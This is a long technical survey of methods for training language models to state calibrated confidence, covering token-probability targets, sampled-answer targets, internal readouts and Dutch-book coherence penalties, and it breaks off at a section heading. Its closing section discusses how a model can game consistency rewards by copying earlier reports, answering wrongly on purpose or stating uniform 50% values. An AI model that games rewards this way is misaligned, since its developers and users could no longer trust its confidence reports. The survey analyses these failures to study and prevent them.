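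Whether token probability is a good target depends on how the model was trained. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, point out that supervised training fits a model's probabilities to the proportions in its data, while reinforcement learning and preference training push probability towards whatever scores better. They gave Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, further supervised training on seven tasks, and its average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Further training with GRPO or on preferences made confidence less reliable.

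There is also no generally superior report to copy. Kim and Kang list earlier comparisons, different ones of which favoured verbal confidence, token probability and agreement between samples. The reports also carry different information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that, in Gemma 3, six summaries of an answer's token probabilities, including their average, minimum and variance, together explained only 10% of the variation in verbal confidence. Training one report to copy the other could therefore erase information that the other lacks.

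### Copying the token probability

Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, trained a model's verbal confidence to match its token probability without using labels. The model answered a multiple-choice question and stated its confidence. The researchers then copied the response, replacing the stated confidence with the token probability of the chosen letter. If the model had written "B" and "95%" but gave "B" a probability of 0.62, they changed "95%" to "62%" in the copy.

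They used 9,348 such pairs for direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. The copy was always the preferred response. The table shows averages over four test sets, with the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Average gap, before | Average gap, after | Rank correlation, before | Rank correlation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.9 | 5.0 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
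| Mistral-7B | 23.0 | 48.9 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 44.0 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Only Gemma's reports moved closer together, and this result is doubtful. Both of its reports were mostly between 90% and 100% before training, so the preferred numbers were mostly in that range too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the training may only have reinforced Gemma's tendency to report high confidence.

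After training, the other two models understated their token probabilities. Mistral usually stated 40% to 50%, while more of its token probabilities lay between 75% and 100%. Llama's stated confidence shifted below 50%, while its token probabilities shifted above 50%. The preferred numbers were token probabilities recorded before training, but training changed the network that had produced them, so they no longer matched the model's token probabilities. This fits the argument by Xie and colleagues that preference training inflates output probabilities.

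The format of the training data may also have contributed. A preference pair shows that 62% is better than 95%, but not that 62% is better than 40%. A model could satisfy many such pairs by avoiding high numbers. A squared penalty would at least have also penalized numbers below the target.

Accuracy also changed. Llama's rose from 47% to 64% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, while Mistral's fell from 33% to 21% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Mistral's accuracy may have fallen partly because the preferred responses included wrong answers, which the training reinforced along with the new confidence.

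There was little reason to think the target was the right one, because it was the probability a chat model gave to a single letter, and other studies found such probabilities to be overconfident after this kind of training. Zhang and colleagues say that they wanted transparency about the model's internal state, not calibration, and that the method is most useful when token probability is the better calibrated of the two reports. They measured agreement and accuracy, but not whether the new confidence better predicted which answers were correct.

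### Copying the pattern of repeated answers

CogAlign, the method of Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, fits verbal confidence to a target computed from ten sampled answers per question. A program groups the answers by meaning and marks each group as right, wrong or an abstention. Let $s$ be the share of right answers, $u$ the share of abstentions, and $H$ the entropy of the errors divided by $\log 10$, which is 0 if all the errors are the same and larger if they are scattered. If some answers are right, the entropy counts abstentions as one more kind of error. The target is

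$$\begin{cases}0.25\,(1-u)(1-H) & \text{if } s=0\\ s+0.25\,(1-s)\,H & \text{if } s>0\end{cases}$$

Four questions show how it works:

| Ten sampled answers | Share right | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Six right, four with the same mistake | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Six right, four with different mistakes | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Ten with the same mistake | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ten with different mistakes | 0 | 0 |

The reward is $1-2|c-\text{target}|$, plus 0.25 if the answer is right. Li and colleagues describe the target as the model's internal confidence, but most of it is measured accuracy. If a model makes the same mistake ten times out of ten, its internal confidence is presumably high, but its target is only 25%. This is an advantage, because a target based only on internal confidence would have trained the model to report high confidence in its mistakes.

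The bonus for entropy is harder to justify. If a random response is right 60% of the time, an honest confidence report is 60%, not 66%. A higher number makes sense only if the model ends up giving its most common answer, which is more likely to be right when the other answers are scattered. The bonus for repeating one mistake cannot be justified this way, because it raises the target for a question the model never got right. The target is also set per question, so a right and a wrong response to the same question should state the same confidence.

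To test the target, the researchers also trained separately on each of its two components, the share of correct samples and the entropy of the samples. The entropy requires no labels. The table shows ECE in percentage points. The familiar questions come from the two datasets used in training, and the others come from four additional datasets.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, familiar | Llama-3-8B, other | Mistral-7B, familiar | Mistral-7B, other |
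|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 23.4 |
| Entropy as target | 11.5 | 9.1 | 15.4 | 11.2 |
| Share right as target | 10.2 | 8.9 | 14.8 | 10.6 |
| CogAlign | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 6.1 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 9.8 | 9.5 | 15.3 | 9.5 |

Entropy did nearly as well as the share of right answers, so the spread of a model's answers was a good substitute for labels on these questions. This substitution works as long as scattered answers tend to be wrong and repeated ones right. CogAlign had the lowest ECE on average, but on sports questions, for example, Llama's ECE was 14.0 with CogAlign and 7.5 with Rewarding Doubt. Accuracy changed little.

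Accurate confidence targets can teach a model very little if they are nearly all the same. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) used supervised training to teach Gemma 3 4B to report confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan was to use only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn mistakes. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, and the model learned to report high confidence on every question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

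Cacioli then dropped the filter, which was not part of the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model wrote either 5% or 95% on almost every question. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it wrote 5% and 77% of the time when it wrote 95%. Accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. The targets were mostly extreme, since the model had been right on all ten samples or none for 85% of the questions. A model trained to copy such targets learns to report extreme confidence, even where it can't predict which extreme is correct.

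### Scoring truth and agreement together

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the general reward. The model writes its confidence after each sentence. The reward adds separate scores for correctness, calibration against the truth, agreement between the stated confidence and how consistently other samples support the sentence, and format.

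The model also predicts how well its stated confidences will match the samples. If 80% of the sentences match and the model predicted 50%, its self-assessment score is $1-(0.5-0.8)^2=0.91$. For responses with above-average agreement, the method multiplies the agreement part of the advantage by 1 plus this score, here 1.91, so a good match counts for more when the model predicted it.

The researchers trained on 2,000 factual questions and tested on ten datasets. The agreement score in the table runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The Brier score compares sample consistency with correctness.

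| Model | Training | Agreement | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Combined reward | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Combined reward and self-assessment | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Combined reward | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | Combined reward and self-assessment | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

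For Qwen, the combined reward alone improved agreement on the training dataset but not on average. Adding self-assessment improved the average too. For Llama, self-assessment improved agreement but worsened the Brier score to 0.26. Always reporting 41%, the model's accuracy, would have given a better score of 0.242. Llama had learned to report its own consistency more faithfully, but that consistency predicted correctness less well than a constant would.

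Liu and colleagues consider this tension between faithfulness and calibration inherent, and leave the choice between them to the user. Wagner and Abend would object to the target itself, and they criticize earlier work for measuring a model's honesty this way. Their objection grows stronger the longer a model trains for correctness, because once the model gives the same answer every time, a perfectly faithful report is 100%, however often that answer is wrong.

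### Reading confidence from the network

A developer can train an internal number directly and use that, instead of making a written number agree with an internal one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* argues for this approach on the grounds that writing confidence as text has two drawbacks that no change to the reward can remove.

One cost is random variation. If a model's written confidence $\hat q$ has mean $\bar q$ and variance $v$, its expected squared distance from any target $t$ is

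$$E[(\hat q-t)^2]=(\bar q-t)^2+v$$

A model that should report 70% but writes 60% half the time and 80% the other half loses 0.01 compared with one that always writes 70%. It can avoid the loss by always writing the same number in the same situation. It could still use different numbers in different situations, but the trained models relied on a handful of values. With RLCR on mathematics, a user who wanted to accept only answers above some confidence had just 15 possible cutoffs.

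The other drawback is a weaker training signal. When a model writes 90% beside a wrong answer, RLCR gives it a reward of −0.81. That reward doesn't indicate whether the stated confidence should go up or down, so training has to sample other values. An internal confidence $c$ is a smooth function of the network's parameters, so the loss $(c-y)^2$ has an exact slope. At $c=0.9$ and $y=0$, the slope with respect to $c$ is 1.8, so gradient descent pushes $c$ down without sampling alternatives.

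The method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The model writes an answer and then an analysis of the answer's weak points. Its confidence is the probability it then gives the "high" token, divided by the total probability of both tokens. Ordinary regression trains this number, while reinforcement learning trains the answer. CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose outcome was far from the model's confidence, on the grounds that the model can learn more from surprising outcomes.

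The table compares methods on Qwen3-8B, averaged over three runs. "Decoupled" is the method of Ma and colleagues.

| Method | Mathematics, accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Code, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.78 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.75 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.83 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.82 |
| Decoupled | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.85 | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.78 |
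| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.93 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.85 |

CREDO kept its advantage over RLCR when models trained on mathematics were tested on code, with an ECE of 0.138 compared with 0.228. CREDO also provided 372 possible cutoffs on mathematics.

To find what caused the gain, the researchers varied how they read the confidence and how they trained it, with one run of each version on mathematics.

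| Confidence comes from | Trained by | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two special tokens | Regression | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.93 |
| The two special tokens | Reward | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.87 |
| The average of the digits the model might write | Regression | 67.6% | 0.251 | 0.67 |
| A small predictor added to a correctness-trained model | Log score | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.90 |

An internal readout trained only by reward was badly calibrated, so the readout alone isn't enough. However, the separate predictor in the last row came close to CREDO on calibration without influencing the model's answers, which weakens the case for the full method. CREDO's advantage over this predictor is mostly in accuracy.

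*SanSi* suggests that rewards can sometimes train an internal probability well. Its reward subtracts the probability of the chosen option. In each of three runs, this produced a lower ECE than a supervised loss (for example, 0.071 against 0.100), with similar accuracy. When there are only a few options, sampling may cover the alternatives well enough that the missing slope doesn't matter.

CREDO's regression target also doesn't quite reward honest reports. Like the decoupled method, it mixes the response's own result with the success rate of its group, here in equal parts and with eight responses per group. Suppose the model is right on half its attempts at a question, but can tell that this attempt has a 90% chance of being right. The best readout is then $0.5625\times0.9+0.4375\times0.5=0.725$, which understates the chance by 17.5 percentage points. CREDO proves this and defends the target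 as a way to reduce noise. Using only the response's own result gave a slightly higher ECE on mathematics (0.101 against 0.094) and a lower one on code (0.034 against 0.052).

Xie and colleagues use a simpler readout. They show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and divide the probability of "Yes" by the total probability of "Yes" and "No". This ratio is a more defensible target for verbal confidence than the answer's token probability because it concerns whether the answer is true. ConfTuner, by Li, Wu and colleagues, is a compromise that trains the network's probabilities directly but still has the model write a number.

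An internal readout avoids the disagreement only for people who use it. Someone who asks the model in conversation how sure it is will still get a written number, which CREDO does not train to match the readout. A developer who wants the two to match could add a consistency penalty with the calibrated readout as its target. That target would at least have been checked against the truth.

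## Penalizing guaranteed betting losses across related questions

The penalties so far compare two reports of the same belief, but a model's answers to different questions can also contradict each other. For example, its probabilities for the three possible results of a football match might add up to 120%. A developer could write a separate penalty for each rule of probability, but would have to decide how much each violation matters. The developer can instead cover all the rules with a single measure, the amount a trader could be certain of winning from the model if its reported probabilities were used as prices for bets.

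### The largest guaranteed profit

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.7 to a statement A and 0.5 to its negation. At these probabilities, a ticket that pays 1 if A is true is worth 0.70, and one that pays 1 if A is false is worth 0.50. A trader sells the model both tickets for 1.20. Exactly one wins, so the trader pays out 1 and keeps 0.20 whether or not A is true. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the trader would profit by buying both tickets from the model instead.

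The trader would make 2.00 by selling ten of each ticket, so the size of the raw profit is not meaningful. Filbry and colleagues therefore use Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test. We can get a measure by limiting the trader to one ticket in total, which may be split. Selling half of each ticket then earns 0.10.

With more questions the best bets are harder to spot, but a linear program can find them. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for event $i$, let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $b_i$ be the number of tickets the trader buys on event $i$, with negative numbers for sales. The largest guaranteed profit is

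$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

The sum is the trader's profit in outcome $j$, and the minimum is the trader's worst-case profit. In the example, both $b_i$ are $-\tfrac12$ and the profit is 0.10 in either outcome.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* gives a less obvious case. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each separate range and sells a third of a ticket on the combination, for a guaranteed profit of 0.011.

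The largest guaranteed profit always equals the distance from the model's reports to the nearest coherent set of reports, where distance means the largest change to any single report. Changing 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 moves each report by 0.10, which matches the profit above.

For one half of the proof, suppose some coherent set of probabilities lies within $d$ of every report. If those probabilities were the true ones, each ticket would be mispriced by at most $d$, so a trader limited to one ticket could make at most $d$ on average. The guaranteed profit is the smallest profit across all outcomes, so it can't exceed the average profit and is also at most $d$.

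The other half of the argument uses the minimax theorem to show that the trader can always guarantee a profit equal to the distance. If the trader could see the probabilities of the outcomes before betting, the best bet would be a whole ticket on the most mispriced event. The probabilities that minimize the model's loss make this largest mispricing as small as possible, and that smallest value is the distance to the nearest coherent set. By the theorem, the trader can guarantee the same profit without seeing the probabilities first.

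A penalty equal to this profit is therefore zero exactly when the reports are coherent. It also depends only on the worst contradiction. When the researchers combined the questions about two stocks without adding any that linked them, the profit was the larger of the two separate profits. During training, fixing a small contradiction would not lower a model's penalty while a larger, unrelated one remained in the same set. Scoring small groups of questions separately avoids this problem.

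### Checking many questions at once

Small groups are also easier to check. The program needs a list of every possible outcome, and $n$ unrelated yes-or-no statements have $2^n$ outcomes, or more than a billion for 30 statements. Deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, so every known method takes impractically long on some large sets.

By contrast, 30 statements form only 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and each triple has at most eight outcomes. Dragonevskiy defines a ladder of coherence by the size of the groups a trader may bet on, and argues that any real system can be coherent only up to some level.

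Passing the lower levels doesn't guarantee passing the higher ones. Suppose a model gives 50% to each of three cities as the only host of an event. Any two of these probabilities are consistent, since they add up to 100%, but all three add up to 150%. A trader who sells the model a third of a ticket on each city makes at least 0.17.

A developer can avoid the problem by first dividing the possibilities into a manageable number of cases, such as rain in Boston but not New York, and then building every question as a combination of those cases, as Andrews (2026) proposes in *Revealed Rationality*. The logical relations between the questions are then known in advance, and the time needed to solve the program grows only polynomially with the number of cases and questions.

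### How much models would lose

*Dutch Books for Language Models* uses this approach with stock returns. The researchers showed a model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and divided the next day's return into four ranges. The ranges combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, the researchers asked the model for the probability of each event in a separate session.

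GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models tested, would have lost 0.002 per ticket on average. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, would have lost 0.199. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. Its answers were identical in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so averaging them helped only modestly. Changes to the prompt had a much larger effect, and some irrelevant notes from the user raised the guaranteed profit up to tenfold. The largest increases came from a user who expressed optimism about the stock and from one who admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. Even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% made the forecasts significantly less coherent.

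Questions that linked two stocks or two days also increased the profit. Adding questions can never reduce it, so the researchers ran a second comparison with the number of questions fixed. Sets with closer logical links still had higher profits, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

Asking about all 14 events in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. The researchers take this as a sign that models could give more coherent forecasts if training encouraged them to think about related events. That is plausible, but a model that sees all the questions can also adjust its numbers until they add up, as happened with stated distributions. The result therefore shows that the model can apply the rules of probability, but doesn't establish that it uses a single set of probabilities to answer each question.

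The size of the profit also gives some information about calibration without any labels. If a model often gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation, the true frequencies in those cases must add up to 1, so the errors in the two reports must total at least 0.2. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, explains that this compares each report with the truth only in cases where the model gave the same pair of reports. Ordinary calibration groups cases by one report at a time, so errors can cancel out. In the weather example, both reports from the forecaster with mismatched negation were perfectly calibrated in this ordinary sense, even though the forecaster would lose money to a trader every morning.

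Kato calculates the smallest calibration error compatible with a system's answers and the logic of the questions. In tests of four systems on two datasets, this minimum ranged from 0.029 to 0.194 across the seven system-dataset combinations that reached the final stage. A coherent system would have a minimum of zero however wrong its answers were, so a zero is not a good sign in itself.

### From checks to rewards

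Researchers used logical consistency as a training signal before they applied it to a model's reports. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on a model's internal activations so that its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 100%. A probe could satisfy this by giving every claim 50%, so the method also rewards it for being confident. The method needs no labels, and Burns and colleagues hoped the probe would find which claims the model represents as true.

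Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that many features besides truth meet both conditions. For example, a probe for what most people believe would also give opposite answers to a claim and its negation, so the training signal does not favour truth over popular opinion.

Daniel Paleka and colleagues later applied consistency checks to forecasts. They tested selected rules, whereas the linear program covers every coherence requirement for a given set of forecasts. According to *Dutch Books for Language Models*, they also found that more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

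Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit as a training penalty. A developer would generate sets of related questions, collect the model's probabilities, and solve the program to compute the penalty. The penalty changes continuously with these probabilities and requires no labels. The developer could also describe the same event in several ways and count any difference in the model's probabilities as a violation. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role within each set, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether different roles should give the same probabilities.

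Andrews presents the penalty as a complement to scores against the truth, because coherent probabilities can still be very inaccurate. Andrews also argues that proper scoring rules do not enforce consistency because they score one event at a time. That claim is too strong, since it holds only for a model that has not fully minimized its score.

A reward of this kind belongs to a set of answers to different questions, whereas standard GRPO scores each response separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general form for rewards over related questions. If $\phi$ measures the consistency of the answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to questions $x_1,\dots,x_n$, training maximizes

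$$\text{ordinary objective}+\lambda\,E\bigl[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\bigr]$$

They consider the objection that this only moves the difficulty, because someone must still decide which questions are related and how. They reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is usually easier than producing the right answers, so another language model could do it. They also warn that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming overly cautious, and recommend keeping the ordinary objective.

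Unlike a language model judge, the linear program calculates the inconsistency exactly. *Dutch Books for Language Models* suggests that this could make the reward less noisy than one from a learned reward model. But the program works only where the logical relations are known, while a judge can compare answers in free text.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) show one way to train on a shared reward. They taught a language model to imitate 100 named coins with different biases by writing sequences of heads and tails. For 50 of the coins, they also taught it to state the probability of heads. They then asked it for the probability of heads for 40 of the other 50, and gave it a higher reward when its answer made its own sequence of flips more likely. This reward is the log score, calculated on the model's own flips instead of real ones.

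On ten coins left out of this stage, the match between the model's stated probabilities and its own flips rose from an $R^2$ of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model taught the true biases of the 40 coins reached 0.62. The reward did not use the true biases, but the model's flips came from training on real data, and the updates changed only the stated number. The model could therefore make its stated numbers accurate by matching them to flips that were already roughly right.

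In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou trained a model with Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, which penalizes guaranteed betting losses on four types of related questions. This produced more coherent answers than fine-tuning on the Brier score, both on questions like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. They conclude that training against coherence violations is more effective than training on labelled answers alone.

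This is believable as a claim about coherence, because a proper score only weakly penalizes small contradictions. But the comparison measures coherence, which only one of the methods was trained for, and the abstract reports no gain in accuracy or calibration. Any mistake in the question types would also become part of the reward. For example, the CoherenceBench test that compares a two-step question with its second step can count coherent answers as violations.

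### Bets between two contexts

Dragonevskiy's method, Arbitra, also penalizes guaranteed losses from bets between two versions of the same question. The ideal text predictor described earlier gives a claim 70% after a formal prompt and 30% after a casual one. A trader can buy a ticket for 0.30 in the casual context, sell it for 0.70 in the formal one and keep 0.40 whether or not the claim is true. The probabilities are coherent within each context, so no bet within a single context would guarantee a profit.

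Dragonevskiy answers the objection that context can be evidence by applying the rule only to contexts the developer has declared equivalent. That declaration is not part of next-word training, so even a larger network would not learn to ignore the differences between those contexts.

The argument therefore depends on the developer choosing the right contexts. The probability that one mountain is higher than another should be the same whether someone asks in Russian or English. But the language may matter for a question about the legal driving age, because it is a clue to which country the user means. Penalizing a difference there would train the model to ignore useful information.

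If a valid argument has five premises and a model gives each of them 95%, coherence requires it to give the conclusion at least 75%. If it gives 70%, a set of bets can guarantee it a loss. This is only a minimum, and a model that gives the conclusion 99% is also coherent, since the conclusion might be true for other reasons. Dragonevskiy therefore seems mistaken to suggest that overconfidence in a conclusion is exploitable in the same way. Bets of this kind would not catch a model that becomes overconfident over a long chain of reasoning, unless it also reported the probability that every step is correct.

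### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy tested these ideas in five experiments. The first measured four small models before any training. The models were asked to judge simple statements about real and fictional things, answering yes or no in Russian or true or false in English, and each model's probability was taken from the first word of its reply. The table shows the guaranteed profit per ticket, which is at most 0.5 for bets on two reports.

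| Model | All bets within one format (median) | Negation in Russian (median) | Negation in English (median) | Russian against English (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.472 | 0.165 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.177 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.038 | 0.105 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.052 | 0.117 | 0.070 |

Dragonevskiy had planned to abandon the project if the figures in the first column were all below 0.05, and they were. The other columns come from a later analysis of the same data. The smallest model would have lost 0.15 per ticket between the two languages, which corresponds to an average difference of 30 percentage points. The 7B model was almost perfectly consistent about capitals but very inconsistent about mountain heights and river lengths, which suggests that its answers changed most where its knowledge was weakest.

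Some apparent contradictions came from how the answers were measured. In one early run, a Cyrillic letter used as an answer option matched the beginning of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers. A third format, in which the model chose a numbered option, barely agreed with the other two. Bets between formats exposed these faults, but penalizing the betting losses would have trained the model on the faults.

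In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts with known answers and added a penalty for the profit that the best bet could guarantee from each pair of reports. This profit is $|p(A)+p(\text{not }A)-1|/2$ for a statement and its negation, and $|p_1-p_2|/2$ for the same statement in two formats. Because both profits depend directly on the network's probabilities, Dragonevskiy could use them as an ordinary training loss, without reinforcement learning.

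The penalty reduced guaranteed betting losses, but in two of the four runs, accuracy on questions that required a chain of comparisons fell to chance. The models in those runs avoided losses either by giving every statement a probability of 50% or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. Training still scored answers about the facts against the truth, but this was not enough to keep the other answers accurate.

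In the third experiment, Dragonevskiy added a calibration anchor, a Brier penalty on the statements in the bets that were known to be true or false. A later experiment tested the anchor without the betting penalty. The table compares averages on new statements, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the betting penalty.

| Training | Negation profit | Profit between formats | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on chains |
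|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% | 73.0% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Facts and betting penalty ($\lambda=1$) | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Facts and anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 | not given | not given |
| Facts, anchor and betting penalty ($\lambda=1$) | 0.0003 | 0.058 | 85.0% | 95.1% |
| Facts, anchor and betting penalty ($\lambda=0.3$) | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

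With both parts, the model became much more coherent and was as accurate as when trained on facts alone. Eight of the ten runs with the lower weight met the stability criterion, and one of the other two narrowly missed it.

The anchor may not be the only reason the model didn't collapse. In the same experiment, Dragonevskiy began saving the model every 200 steps and keeping the version with the best combination of accuracy and coherence on separate validation questions. This would also help avoid a collapsed model, and Dragonevskiy did not test the two changes separately.

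The fourth row shows what the betting penalty contributed. The anchor alone reduced contradictions between statements and their negations, as expected, because it trained the two towards opposite answers. It did not reduce disagreement between formats, so here a separate penalty helped a model that was still short of the optimum.

The gain carried over to one kind of question that the penalty did not cover. If mountain A is higher than mountain B, and B is higher than mountain C, then A must be higher than C. Training on facts alone raised the profit from violations of this rule from 0.004 to 0.020, and adding the anchor and the betting penalty lowered it to 0.0015. The earlier experiment that tested conjunctions showed no clear improvement on them.

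Making answers coherent without training is less useful. Dragonevskiy also moved the untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent set. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on statements paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on statements asked in two formats, because forcing the answers to agree sometimes moved the better answer towards the worse one.

### Larger models and a learned trader

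The fourth experiment applied the same training to Qwen2.5-7B. The negation profit fell from 0.118 to zero, and the profit between formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030. But one of the four runs collapsed, with 51.3% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the stability criterion. Halving the betting penalty's weight or raising the anchor's weight produced four healthy runs out of four. With two runs per setting, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the right balance between the two weights changes with model size.

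The same experiment, again using the 1.5B model, replaced the formulas for the best bet with a small trader network. The trader divided its stake among eight possible bets, four of which were worthless because their statements weren't related. Without being given direct labels for the worthless bets, it learned to put 75% of its stake on the four genuine ones, up from about 50%, and the model became as coherent as it had with the formulas. Learning which claims are related matters for ordinary text, where nobody can list them all in advance. However, accuracy on chains of comparisons was only 73.5%, about the same as with no training, so learning against a changing opponent may limit gains in accuracy.

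The final experiment included a replication with Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family. The profit between formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061, and accuracy on facts was higher than in the comparison runs (82.2% against 77.6%). The training also worked for a negation phrase it had not included, where the profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the model trained only on facts.

Dragonevskiy then re-examined the measurements from before training to find out why the larger Qwen models had seemed so coherent. Answers were scored for certainty, from 0 for a probability of 50% to 1 for complete certainty. The 7B model scored close to 1 on nearly every type of question. Even its 10th percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, and a score of 0.70 corresponds to a probability of about 95% or 5%. Yet many of the statements were about fictional things, for which the honest answer was 50%.

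A model that is certain of a statement and certain that its negation is false loses nothing to a trader, even if it has no grounds for either answer. Matta and colleagues found that verbal confidences near 100% also satisfied the rule for multiplying probabilities almost automatically. SmolLM3 did better than the Qwen models because it was much more confident about real things than about fictional ones. The problem may therefore come from how the Qwen models were trained and not from size alone. The trader's guaranteed profit can't be used to tell the two kinds of model apart, so a developer who uses it as a reward also needs to check how confident the model is about things it cannot know.

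## How a model can score well on consistency without honest uncertainty

Besides expressing unfounded certainty, a model can satisfy a joint reward without honest reports in several ways. It can answer wrongly on purpose, or report 50% for everything when training lacks a calibration anchor. It can also copy one report from another, avoid committing itself, or state numbers unrelated to what it does. Dishonest numbers can also earn more reward when a forecast changes events, or when other rewards favour confidence.

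### Copying an earlier report

If one response contains both a verbal confidence and a stated distribution, the model can derive the distribution from the confidence. After writing "St. Louis, 70%", it can give St. Louis 70% in the distribution and divide the other 30% among rival cities. The gap between the two reports is then zero, whatever the first number was.

Copying even gets a higher reward than honestly assessing the answer twice, because a copied number leaves no gap to penalize. If two independent assessments are right on average but each has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their expected squared gap is $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$. That is almost as large as the penalty of 0.0225 for the 15-point contradiction in the Olympics example.

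A developer can prevent a model from copying its first report by asking for the second in a new chat. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes a strict version of this method, used in an experiment where some instructions told the model to answer falsely. Because a report of low confidence might merely repeat that instruction, the researchers showed the same model only the question and its final answer, without the instructions, the reasoning or the earlier confidence. The model can still judge the answer by cues in its wording, so the method tests only whether the report depends on the earlier context.

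Reports from separate chats will differ somewhat even if the model never copies one report from another. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 again how likely their answers to 99 trivia questions were to be right. One prompt reworded the request and another asked for the chance of being wrong. Confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% confidence threshold. A developer therefore needs to measure the gap between reports both within one response and between chats, before and after training. If only the gap within a response shrinks, the model has probably learned to copy.

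Another test keeps the prompt and changes the answer. Kim and Kang inserted either the correct answer or another model's plausible mistake, and let the model write only the probability. Its confidence differed little between the two. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models are more confident in their own answer than in the same answer from a user. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that confidence in the same partial reasoning was lower, on average, in the baseline prompt than in prompts with additional context. Confidence reports that agree in the training format may therefore disagree in ordinary use.

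There is also evidence that stated confidence can depend on more than earlier text. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* examined Gemma 3 27B with prompts that contained an answer but no earlier confidence to copy. The researchers replaced the network's activations just after a high-confidence answer with those from the same point after a low-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The model had apparently assessed the answer before it had to write a number. A consistency penalty could still teach a model to ignore that assessment whenever it has an earlier number to copy.

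Comparing answers from separate chats won't reveal a mistake that the model makes in all of them. Meyer and colleagues sampled three more answers to each question. All three new answers repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

### Agreement by not committing

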